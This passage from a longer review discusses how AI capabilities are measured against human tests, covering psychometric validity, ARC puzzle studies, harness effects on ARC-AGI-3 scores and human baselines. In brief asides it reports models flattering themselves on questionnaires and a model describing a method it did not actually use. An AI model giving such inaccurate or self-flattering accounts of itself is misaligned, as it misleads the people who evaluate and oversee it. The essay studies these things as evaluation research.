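The abilities also differ in how much they matter outside the laboratory. AI can identify anonymous writers cheaply, which is already a practical threat to privacy. Next-word prediction has little use by itself, but a language model's other abilities developed from it. Subliminal learning is a plausible risk in training, though the experiments use preferences that researchers planted on purpose.

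An ability can also seem non-human mainly because people haven't practised it. Grandmasters could learn some of AlphaZero's ideas. A patient investigator could follow the clues that reveal who a forum user is, and anyone who has driven in Melbourne could recognise a mention of a hook turn as a clue to that city. Next-word prediction is harder to judge, since five hours of practice made no difference but years might. A person could also learn some of the clues in a medical image if someone first worked out what they were.

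AI models can run as ten thousand copies and receive another model's skills as a file, and no amount of practice would let a person do either. These are the clearest cases of abilities that people lack, and among the easiest to predict, because they follow from the fact that a model is software. Examiners don't need to watch a model for months to discover them, but they do need to record how many copies ran, how long they took and what they cost.

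## What goes wrong when a machine takes a human test?

Even when a test covers the right ability, a machine's score may not mean what the same score means for a person. A bar examiner can assume that candidates won't make up court cases, because law graduates who can apply a precedent also know that it has to exist. The skill and the knowledge go together in people because of how they learn law, but they may not in a model.

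Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) warn in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that publicity about AI taking the bar exam encourages misplaced trust. A case from Wyoming illustrates this kind of trust, though we don't know whether the lawyers involved had heard of an exam result. In 2025 a US judge there penalised three lawyers who had cited fake cases generated by AI.

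### When equal scores mean different things

Psychologists have a name for the property that a test can lose when it moves from people to machines: measurement invariance. A test has it for two groups if members with the same level of the tested ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*),

where *X* stands for the answers, *ξ* for the ability, *g* for the group and *F* for the distribution of answers. Once we know someone's ability, knowing their group tells us nothing more about how they will score.

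A simple formula for a score helps to explain what can go wrong:

*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*.

Here *α* is the score of a candidate with zero ability, *λ* (the "loading") is the number of points each unit of ability adds, and *ε* is random error. Researchers can estimate *α* and *λ* separately for each group and check whether they match.

Suppose a bar exam has a pass mark of 70. Among people, *α* is 40 and *λ* is 10, so a typical candidate needs an ability of 3 to pass. A model that has memorised many published questions might have an *α* of 70 and a *λ* of only 2. It would pass with an ability of 0, and an examiner using the human scale would overrate its ability as 3. A later model with the same *α* and *λ* but an ability of 5 would score 80, and the examiner would underrate its ability as 4.

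Measurement invariance concerns only the ability a test is meant to measure. Even if it held for a test of legal reasoning, a model that passed might still make up cases.

### Evidence from questionnaires

Despite the title of their paper, Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models and people on the same test can be informative. They object to treating a model's score as a measurement of a human trait before anyone has checked that the test is valid for models. A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm might also show a number, but that number would not be a heart rate.

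The evidence comes from a personality questionnaire. One item, meant to measure open-mindedness, asks whether the respondent "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on that trait was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for about 36% of the variation in their answers (0.60 squared). Across 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation.

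This comparison is weaker than it looks because the human figure reflects differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 figure reflects differences between repeated runs of one model, which may be mostly random. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items, so the researchers had to drop those items. They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is open to dispute.

A larger study by Meyer and colleagues, summarised in *GYROval* (2026), avoids this problem by comparing 56 models on 29 questionnaires. These questionnaires often ask about a trait in both directions. Someone who agrees that they are outgoing will usually disagree that they are quiet, and among people the correlation between the two kinds of item ranged from −0.69 to −0.82. Among models it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81. Models that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite, so their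 answers mainly reflected a habit of answering in a certain way. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation among models to such habits, compared with 9–16% among people.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites findings that translating an item can shift a model's score by 5–20%, and that models describe themselves more flatteringly as a questionnaire goes on. This tendency is stronger in more capable models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined tests of sexism, racism and morality. Sühr and colleagues report that models' scores on these tests poorly predicted their behavior in related tasks.

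Nearly all this evidence concerns questionnaires, which have no right answers. A habit of agreeing can produce a personality profile, but it can't produce a correct proof or a sound legal argument. The evidence therefore makes a strong case against questionnaires, but a case against exams needs separate evidence. Strict invariance also often fails between human cultures, and *GYROval* notes that researchers disagree about whether comparisons require it. A small failure might be tolerable, but a correlation that changes sign is not a small failure.

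Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that models' errors on human tests, including exams, can violate an assumption of the standard theory of human testing. The theory treats a score as true ability plus random error, which cancels out over many questions. But a model's errors often depend on the wording of the question, the model's settings and the earlier conversation, and these effects can all push the score the same way. Most benchmarks give each question in only one wording, so adding more questions in the same style may not help. Jo and Wilson want testers to adapt the theory by adding these effects to its formula and measuring them.

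### When a pass proves too little

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave a lecture on these problems at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 and published a version as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She lists several ways a model can pass a test without having the ability the test is named after. The questions may have been in its training data, which researchers call contamination. If the data contained only similar questions, the model may piece together an answer from them.

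A test can also contain a shortcut, an accidental clue to the right answer. Mitchell's *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024) describes a network that seemed to recognise skin cancer in photographs but relied heavily on whether the picture included a ruler, which was less common in photographs of harmless growths.

Long before language models existed, programs could pass human tests by using solutions their developers had worked out. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that a program's developers can study the puzzles in an intelligence test, find a general solution and write it into the program. ANALOGY, a program from the 1960s, was built in much the same way, so its score reflected its programmer's reasoning.

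A tester can check for these problems by changing something that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the score holds up. Chollet's ARC puzzles, which are used in the ARC-AGI tests, show a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Testers usually give models the colours as digits from 0 to 9, and the choice of digit for each colour is arbitrary. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, replaced the digits with symbols such as ! and &. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's score fell from 79% to 65% on the first version of ARC-AGI and from 23% to 15% on the second.

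Beger and colleagues suspect that training on ARC puzzles had made the model too used to the digits, but they call the experiment preliminary. Another possible explanation is that rows of punctuation split into tokens less neatly than rows of digits, which would have made the grids harder to read without making the reasoning any harder. Either way, the model kept most of its score on the easier test.

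### What rule did the model find?

A correct answer doesn't show which rule the solver used, so Beger and colleagues asked for the rule as well. They used ConceptARC, a simpler set of ARC-style puzzles built around 16 ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each idea has ten tasks with three test grids each, for 480 puzzles in all. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell (2023) had found that GPT-4 did far worse than people on these puzzles.

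The new study tested three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each puzzle, a model had one attempt to give the finished grid and a rule in plain English. Each model received the puzzles as digits in one condition and as pictures in another, with and without the ability to write and run Python code. The human answers came from an earlier study, in which online participants saw only pictures.

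The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into those the puzzle's designer intended, unintended rules that still fitted all the examples, and wrong ones. When four raters judged the same 192 rules independently, any two of them agreed about 85% of the time.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude Sonnet 4 gave that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour code, and removing the first two. Its rule fitted the examples by coincidence but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The rule also used the numerical order of the colour codes, which someone looking at the colours couldn't have seen.

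The table gives the results for models that could run code.

| Model | Correct grids from digits | Intended rule, among those correct grids | Correct grids from pictures | Intended rule from pictures, all puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

People got 73% of the grids right, slightly fewer than o3 did when it was given the grids as digits. Mitchell says that when their grids were correct, models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%. More than a quarter of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, so accuracy alone would make o3 seem to have matched human abstract reasoning when it had not.

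The human figure is less certain than it sounds, because it leaves out the 19% of people's rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If none of those people had the intended rule in mind, the figure would be 74%, about the same as for o3 and Gemini. Some of them probably did, since someone can solve a puzzle properly and describe the solution badly, but the true gap could still be well below 20 points. People also never saw the digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given digits might use some of the same shortcuts, and that nobody has tested this.

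The rule a model states may also not be the one it used. In more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the stated rule matched the grid that the model produced. This is only partial evidence that the model used the rule. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, which matched its answer, but it had added them differently. Matches on wrong grids are more convincing, because a model that states an odd rule and then makes exactly the mistake the rule leads to probably used that rule or something very like it.

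With pictures, by contrast, the scores understated how often the models found the intended rule. All three models stated the rule more often than they produced the correct grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, and such errors affected 49% to 77% of the picture puzzles, depending on the model. Running code helped o3 a great deal, probably because it could use image-processing programs. Without code, it got only 5.6% of the picture puzzles right.

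Even the format of the answer could affect the score. Without code, Claude Sonnet 4 got 60.2% of the digit puzzles right under the official rules. Accepting correct grids with formatting errors, such as misplaced commas, raised its score to 72.5%, almost the same as people's. The change was small for most other models.

These models are now old, and Beger and colleagues didn't repeat the rule ratings on newer ones. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles based on the same ideas, each with ten test grids, and gave them to recent models whose weights are public. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but no model got all ten grids right on more than 24% of the puzzles. If errors were spread at random, a model scoring 63.5% would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles, so the models seem to master some rules thoroughly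 and miss others. They report no human score for comparison.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined how the models represent the puzzles internally. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, had similar representations even when their rules were quite different. The models grouped puzzles less by the concepts ConceptARC was designed to test. They therefore seem to form general concepts, though not always the intended ones.

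### When a failure proves too little

Millière and Rathkopf think researchers are quick to question a model's successes but slow to question its failures. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. The failure may have been caused by an auxiliary factor, which is something other than that ability. They distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor.

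The first kind of problem is that the task makes an extra demand. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether language models can distinguish the grammatical "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "every child have studied". One way is to show a model both sentences and ask which is better. Another is to compare the probabilities it assigns to them. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. To answer the question, a model has to judge grammar explicitly, which is a separate skill from following it, just as many people can speak a language perfectly without being able to explain its rules.

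Sometimes the extra demand also affects only one of the groups being compared. Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people and models on sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where "are" has to agree with "keys" rather than the nearer nouns. People did better. Andrew Lampinen pointed out in reply that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few worked examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

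Lampinen's result shows that the original comparison was unfair, whether his examples taught the models the skill or only explained the task. The practice that people received could also have taught them the skill.

The second kind of auxiliary factor is too little computation. A standard language model that has to answer immediately can't solve many problems that require a series of steps, but it may solve them if it can write the steps down. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of an experimental model that can repeat an internal processing step as often as the tester allows. It processed a passage about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, and after more, it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

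The third kind is interference between processes inside the network, as when the memorised answers got in the way of a general method for modular addition. Later work found that even a fully trained network can contain two methods, and the worse one may spoil the better one's results.

This evidence is now dated. Hu and Frank's point applied mainly to small models, and the replies about nested sentences date from 2022 and 2023. Developers now train many models to reason in steps before they answer, which removes much of the second obstacle. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, did nearly as well on rare tasks as on common ones, unlike GPT-4. That gives some support to Millière and Rathkopf, since some of the earlier failures turned out to depend on how the model had to answer. It isn't conclusive, because the new training may also have given models abilities that the old ones lacked.

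People can also use the idea of an auxiliary factor to explain away a failure, by saying that the model would have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or another tool. That claim is testable only if they say beforehand which help should make the difference. The failure also still matters to an employer who can't provide that help.

### The dispute over altered alphabets

Researchers have argued about both kinds of mistake over a single puzzle. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? Most people say *ijl*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 puzzles like this and three other kinds of analogy. GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of them.

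Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that GPT-3 was relying on familiar sequences, so they wrote new versions of the problems with an altered alphabet, which they showed to the solver. If *c* and *k* trade places, for example, the alphabet begins *a, b, k, d*. If *abk* then changes to *abd*, *ijc* should change to *ijl*, because *c* stands where *k* used to be. Other versions used symbols instead of letters. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alongside 136 people, and the people did significantly better than every model.

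Their best argument is that people did about as well on the altered alphabets as on the normal one. Someone who understands the analogy only needs to look up the next letter in the new order. A model that can solve the puzzle only with the alphabet it has seen millions of times probably wasn't using a general ability.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the altered puzzles test counting as well as analogy. With an unfamiliar alphabet, the solver must work out each letter's position, and language models of that time counted badly unless they could run a program to do it. People also have to track positions, but they can easily look back at the printed alphabet. On this view, GPT-4's errors with the altered alphabet reflected its undisputed weakness at counting.

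The counting argument doesn't obviously explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results, which came from puzzles where the solver fills in a blank in a grid of digits. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that moving the blank from the bottom right corner to another position made little difference to people, but models struggled. The grids require no counting through an alphabet. Perhaps some other obstacle caused the models' difficulty, but Lewis and Mitchell's explanation covers both results, while Webb and colleagues need a second explanation.

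The exchange concerned models up to GPT-4, so it doesn't show how the models of late 2026 would do with altered alphabets. In the nearest recent experiment, GPT-5.2 scored lower when symbols replaced digits, a change that shouldn't have mattered. The same question remains open there, because the drop could come from reliance on familiar material or from trouble reading the new symbols. Current models can often run their own programs, so if Webb and colleagues are right, altered alphabets should now cause them little trouble.

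### What Clever Hans can teach testers

Mitchell thinks AI researchers should learn from psychologists who study infants and animals, because those psychologists can't ask their subjects how they solved a problem either. She proposes six principles:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in whatever you are testing.
2. Doubt your explanation, and design control experiments that could prove it wrong.
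3. Make new variations of the test to see whether the ability is robust and general.
4. Find out how the subject gets its answers.
5. Keep performance and competence apart.
6. Study the errors, and publish results that disappoint.

Her example for the second principle is Clever Hans, a horse in early 1900s Germany who answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. He could do this even when his trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then ran controls and found that Hans couldn't answer if he couldn't see the questioner's face or if the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans was using slight changes in the questioner's expression as cues to stop tapping. Questioners made them unintentionally, and even Pfungst couldn't fully suppress them.

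Using a questioner who doesn't know the answer is a better control than hiding the questioner from Hans. A horse that really could add might still fail when he can't see the questioner, perhaps because it unsettles him, which would be an auxiliary factor. When the questioner is visible but doesn't know the answer, the sum is no harder and only the clue is missing, so Hans's failure is much stronger evidence that he couldn't add.

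Such controls can take years to get right. In 2007 researchers reported that infants who saw one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down preferred the helper. In 2012 a second team noticed that the climber had bounced only after being helped, and found that infants' choices followed the bouncing. The first team's lead author replied with new experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no clear preference for the helper. Mitchell complains that AI research rarely allows this kind of exchange, because conferences reward novelty and models change quickly.

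### Telling the two mistakes apart

Mitchell mainly warns against reading too much into a model's successes, while Millière and Rathkopf mainly warn against reading too much into its failures. These warnings are compatible. Mitchell's fifth principle covers hidden competence, and she cites Hu and Frank, while Millière and Rathkopf accept that models can be right for the wrong reasons. But the warnings support different explanations when a model passes the usual version of a test and fails a changed one. Mitchell's suggests that the model passed without having the ability being tested, while Millière and Rathkopf's suggests that the change added an obstacle.

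To decide between the two explanations, a tester has to remove the suspected obstacle while keeping the change, so that the explanations predict different results. For the altered alphabet, the tester could print a number beside each letter so that nobody has to count. A separate test could ask for the letter at a given position, without an analogy.

| Test | If the model relies on familiar sequences | If it understands the analogy but counts badly |
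|---|---|---|
| Normal alphabet | Passes | Passes |
| Altered alphabet | Fails | Fails |
| Altered alphabet with numbered letters | Still fails | Passes |
| Finding a letter by its position | May pass | Fails |

Only the last two rows can distinguish between the explanations, and both may be partly right. If a model scored 90% with the normal alphabet, 50% with the altered one and 80% with numbered letters, counting would account for about 30 of the 40 lost points.

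The numbered alphabet must not give away the solution. Testers can check this by giving it to a weaker model that fails even the normal puzzles. If that model starts to pass, the numbers give away part of the solution. People should also take every version, with the same instructions and examples as the models. Testers should vary the wording so that the result doesn't depend on one awkward sentence.

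Millière and Rathkopf also recommend looking inside the network, since that is the most direct way to tell whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure. They add that researchers can find a mechanism that looks right but contributes little to the model's answers, so anyone who finds a circuit for analogies would still have to switch it off and see whether the model stops solving the puzzles.

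## What is the case for comparing AI with people?

Defenders of comparing AI with people give four reasons to keep doing it, even though human tests can mislead in many ways. They say an intelligence test is fair only if the test-takers start with similar knowledge. Employers want to know whether a machine can do a person's job. Readers understand a score better with a human score beside it. And AI systems learn from human work and operate among people.

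### Intelligence as efficient learning

The argument about starting knowledge comes from Chollet's 2019 paper. If one student learns a card game in ten minutes and another needs a month to play equally well, they have the same skill, but most of us would call the first student the better learner. A machine's skill is even weaker evidence of how well it learns, because its developers can keep giving it more rules and more practice. Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, says this lets them "buy" skill.

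Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in gaining new skills. In simplified form, averaged over the tasks a system learns to do,

intelligence = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience),

where the difficulty is greater the more a task differs from what the system has practised. All three quantities are amounts of information that nobody can calculate exactly, so the formula is a guide for designing tests.

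Prior knowledge is one reason to design intelligence tests around people. People are born with, or soon acquire, some basic expectations, such as that objects don't vanish when something passes in front of them. A tester can't remove these from people, but can choose tasks that need no other prior knowledge and make sure the machine starts with the same expectations. Chollet also thinks that no system learns everything well, so a tester has to choose a range of tasks. If the goal is humanlike general intelligence, the obvious choice is the range that people can learn.

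*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence, but doubts that it is all we mean by the word. A mathematician who proves a theorem after thirty years of study has still done something intelligent. Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning is more useful for predicting how a system will cope with something new than for describing what it can already do.

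### From grids to games

The ARC-AGI tests are Chollet's attempt to put the definition into practice. The first version, which he published with the paper, contains the coloured-grid puzzles. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising one doesn't help much with the next. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20%, and for years making language models larger barely raised their scores. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing.

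The second version, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with several steps, which take people about five minutes to work out. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, though without the competition's tight limits on computing.

These scores may partly reflect practice. While solving ARC puzzles, Gemini correctly called the digit 3 green and the digit 6 magenta, although nobody had told it which colour each digit stood for. The foundation concludes that ARC puzzles were well represented in Gemini's training data, and believes that leading models have learned from many similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. Chollet's definition requires testers to account for such practice, but outside testers rarely know how much a model has had.

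In March 2026 ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 simple games on a 64-by-64 grid, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. To make practice less useful, the foundation published only 25 of the games and made the hidden ones different.

The score depends on how many moves the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the AI takes *a*, the AI scores about (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap slightly above the human level. An AI that takes 20 moves where people take 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Time spent thinking between moves doesn't affect the score, so the test measures how much experience of the game a player needs.

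When the test launched, no leading model reached 1%. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports Chollet's view that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, and scores did rise rapidly within six months.

### Why one model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got both scores on the same 55 hidden games on the same day. The scores differed mainly because of the harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game and passes back its moves. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long.

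OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Without those settings, it had to work out the game afresh at every move. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the foundation's own runs with Astra also showed a large effect. The table comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

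| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous scores also come from different effort settings, but this explains little of the gap, because the adapter still scored 98.6% at maximum effort. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps with no reasoning it put more of its thinking into its notes, which it could keep.

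The human players kept their memories from one move to the next. The adapter is closer to their conditions in this respect, so 98.6% or 99.9% is probably the fairer score to compare with theirs. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them all alike. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to win under the Standard harness. It now publishes both scores.

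Other conditions still differed. People saw pictures, while the model received each grid as text. The best run with the adapter cost about $340 a game, whereas the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they completed. In a third harness, Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and planning programs. The foundation doesn't treat those results as comparable with people's, because its human players had no such tools.

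With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to continue to need fewer moves. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date the arrival of AGI to about this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The foundation calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life often lacks.

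Chollet's approach produced a test that people could do and leading models could not, at a time when those models were passing professional exams. Scores on the test have since shown how quickly that gap closed. But the score counts only moves within a game. A model that has already trained on millions of games might need few moves in a new one, and so might a person who has played video games since childhood. So the test doesn't establish that Astra learns as efficiently as people in Chollet's full sense.

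### A checklist of human abilities

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together in people.

"A Definition of AGI" proposes a test covering ten areas, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories.

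This partly answers the complaint that "human level" is vague, since anyone can see what the total includes. The separate scores also show how uneven a model is. The total is harder to defend. Equal weights are simple, but the theory doesn't imply that hearing matters as much as mathematics. Adding the scores also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. The geometric mean would give both models zero, because neither can store long-term memories. Fares Fourati proposed a less severe rule that still penalises unevenness and gives GPT-5 about 24%. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a high total can hide a weakness that limits the whole system.

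A deeper objection is that the ten areas come from correlations among people, and a model's abilities may not divide in the same way. Memory is one example, since a model can answer questions about a whole book by keeping it in its context (the text available while it works), without storing anything permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as a workaround, partly because it takes a lot of computation and wouldn't suit a job that lasts for weeks. That is a sound reason because it concerns what the model can do, whereas marking the model down merely because people remember differently would be mechanistic chauvinism.

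The definition also leaves out abilities that people lack. This is reasonable for judging whether a system has the human range of abilities, but it makes the total score a poor measure of everything the system can do.

### Can it do the job?

Some people care less about what intelligence is than about whether a machine can do paid work. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. ARC Prize calls automating most such work a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence". An employer can accept that criticism and still want to know whether a machine can do a job.

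OpenAI released a test of such work, GDPval, in September 2025. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. On a sample of 220 tasks, they rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the professional or better just under half the time. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026), so it is unclear whether Astra, despite its success at the games, meets OpenAI's own definition.

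Much of the critics' argument doesn't apply to GDPval, because it tests models on the work itself. But a job is more than a series of well-described tasks. GDPval's tasks came with instructions and the necessary files, whereas a lawyer often has to find out what the client wants. The share of comparisons a model wins also doesn't show how much harm its worst answers would do.

In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object to the idea that AI should work alone. They argue that testing AI against people encourages developers to build replacements for workers, and that researchers should test people and AI together. An AI's score when working alone can be a poor guide to how well it works with people. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which the most accurate AI was not always the best partner, because people found its mistakes harder to predict.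 In another study, people and AI together judged the quality of medical reviews with 89–96% accuracy, better than either alone. Other teams did worse, because adding an AI often reduced communication and trust.

This is a good reason to add another kind of test, but Kulveit and colleagues still want to test AI on its own. A self-driving car, for example, has to be safe by itself. Their proposal also keeps people as a standard of comparison, since a tester can't tell whether the AI helped without knowing how well the person does alone.

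### Which people?

Few readers know whether 62.7% on a set of games is good. A human score gives them something to compare it with, but they also need to know who the people were and what the score means.

The claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from records of play that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games under the rules used for AI. Astra's 62.7% looks poor compared with the 100% figure but good compared with the average tester's estimated score. Neither comparison is exact, because the 48% is an estimate for the public games and Astra played the hidden ones, which are harder.

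The percentage is also hard to interpret by itself, because systems with different weaknesses can get similar scores. A system that finishes every level but takes about 26% more moves than the baseline would score roughly 63%. A system that matches the baseline but can't finish the last of five levels would score 67%.

The foundation compared Astra with the "median tested human". *VISTA* (2026) explains that the baseline for each level includes only people who completed it, who may be just two or three of the ten on a hard level. Beating their median is more impressive than beating a typical member of the public, who might have given up. The foundation used a different standard at launch, the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

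Even a well-defined score can mislead when people repeat it without saying how it was measured. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news stories, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, so the comparison greatly exaggerated the progress between the two models.

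"Human level" was ambiguous in the original ARC puzzles too. In 2024 Solim LeGris and colleagues tested 1,729 people on 800 of them. They averaged 76% on the easier half and 64% on the harder half. But for 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one person found the solution within three attempts. An AI that scored 80% would beat the average person and still fail many puzzles that someone in the group solved.

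Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 and concluded that researchers had neither measured nor documented them well enough to support reliable comparisons with AI. They want researchers to report who the participants were, how they were selected, and what instructions, tools and time they had. Participants can vary widely even within one paper. *VISTA* compares its system with members of the public on ARC-AGI-3, with 106 online participants on another set of games, and with 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, on a test of mazes and tangled lines.

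The answer key can be as weak as the baseline. Also in 2025, Lance Ying and colleagues asked people to judge questions from ten existing benchmarks and found that the participants' answers often differed from the official ones. Participants also disagreed with one another or were unsure, while the benchmarks usually accepted a single answer. If a test is meant to show whether a model understands a social situation as people do, an answer that many people reject is a poor standard. The problem matters little in arithmetic, where the correct answer doesn't depend on opinion.

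The right comparison group depends on the purpose. Someone hiring an accountant should compare a model with working accountants rather than with the average adult. For a claim that anyone can do a task, the share of ordinary people who succeed is more informative than the best person's score.

The right comparison may also be with a group. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) calls it a category error to compare AI with individuals, because human intelligence depends on shared language, institutions and knowledge built up over generations. The paper is right that an individual's score is weak evidence of what humanity can do. But a hospital choosing between a model and one more radiologist needs to compare the model with an individual, and that radiologist has also learned from previous generations.

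Rodriguez Louro and Rodger add that AI systems work in isolation and don't cooperate, but METR's later report of coordinating agents weakens that claim.

### Learning from people and working among them

The remaining defence of comparing AI with people is that language models learned from human writing, so human tasks are a sensible place to look for their abilities. People also use AI systems, and often only they can judge whether the results are good. For example, a translation that confuses its readers is a bad one, however the model produced it.

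Because AI models learn from human work, they are more likely to have seen a test's questions during training, a problem known as contamination. A good test therefore needs human tasks that are new to the model. Established exams are convenient because many people have taken them, but that also makes their questions more likely to be in the training data.

An AI that works among people needs different tests from the ones we give each other. A model that helps a traveller has to read a station clock, which no professional exam checks. It also has to explain a change of platform in a way the traveller understands. A tester can check this by watching whether travellers reach the right train, without knowing how well another person would have explained it.

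## Can intelligence be measured without reference to people?

People are a convenient standard for measuring intelligence partly because it is hard to find another. To rank very different systems, a tester needs a set of tasks and a way to decide how much each one counts. The tester can take tasks from human life and use human scores to see which are hard. A measure that doesn't refer to people needs another source for the tasks and another way to weight them.

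### Every environment a computer can simulate

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use mathematics to define intelligence as the ability to do well in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts. After each action, it receives an observation and a reward from its environment, and the reward is a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, but a good agent that notices the coins are biased will switch. Because the reward defines the goal without words, the same setup works for a person, a dog or a program.

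An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*μ*, *π*),

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* in the set *E*. The symbols mean the following:

- *π* is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in the same way.
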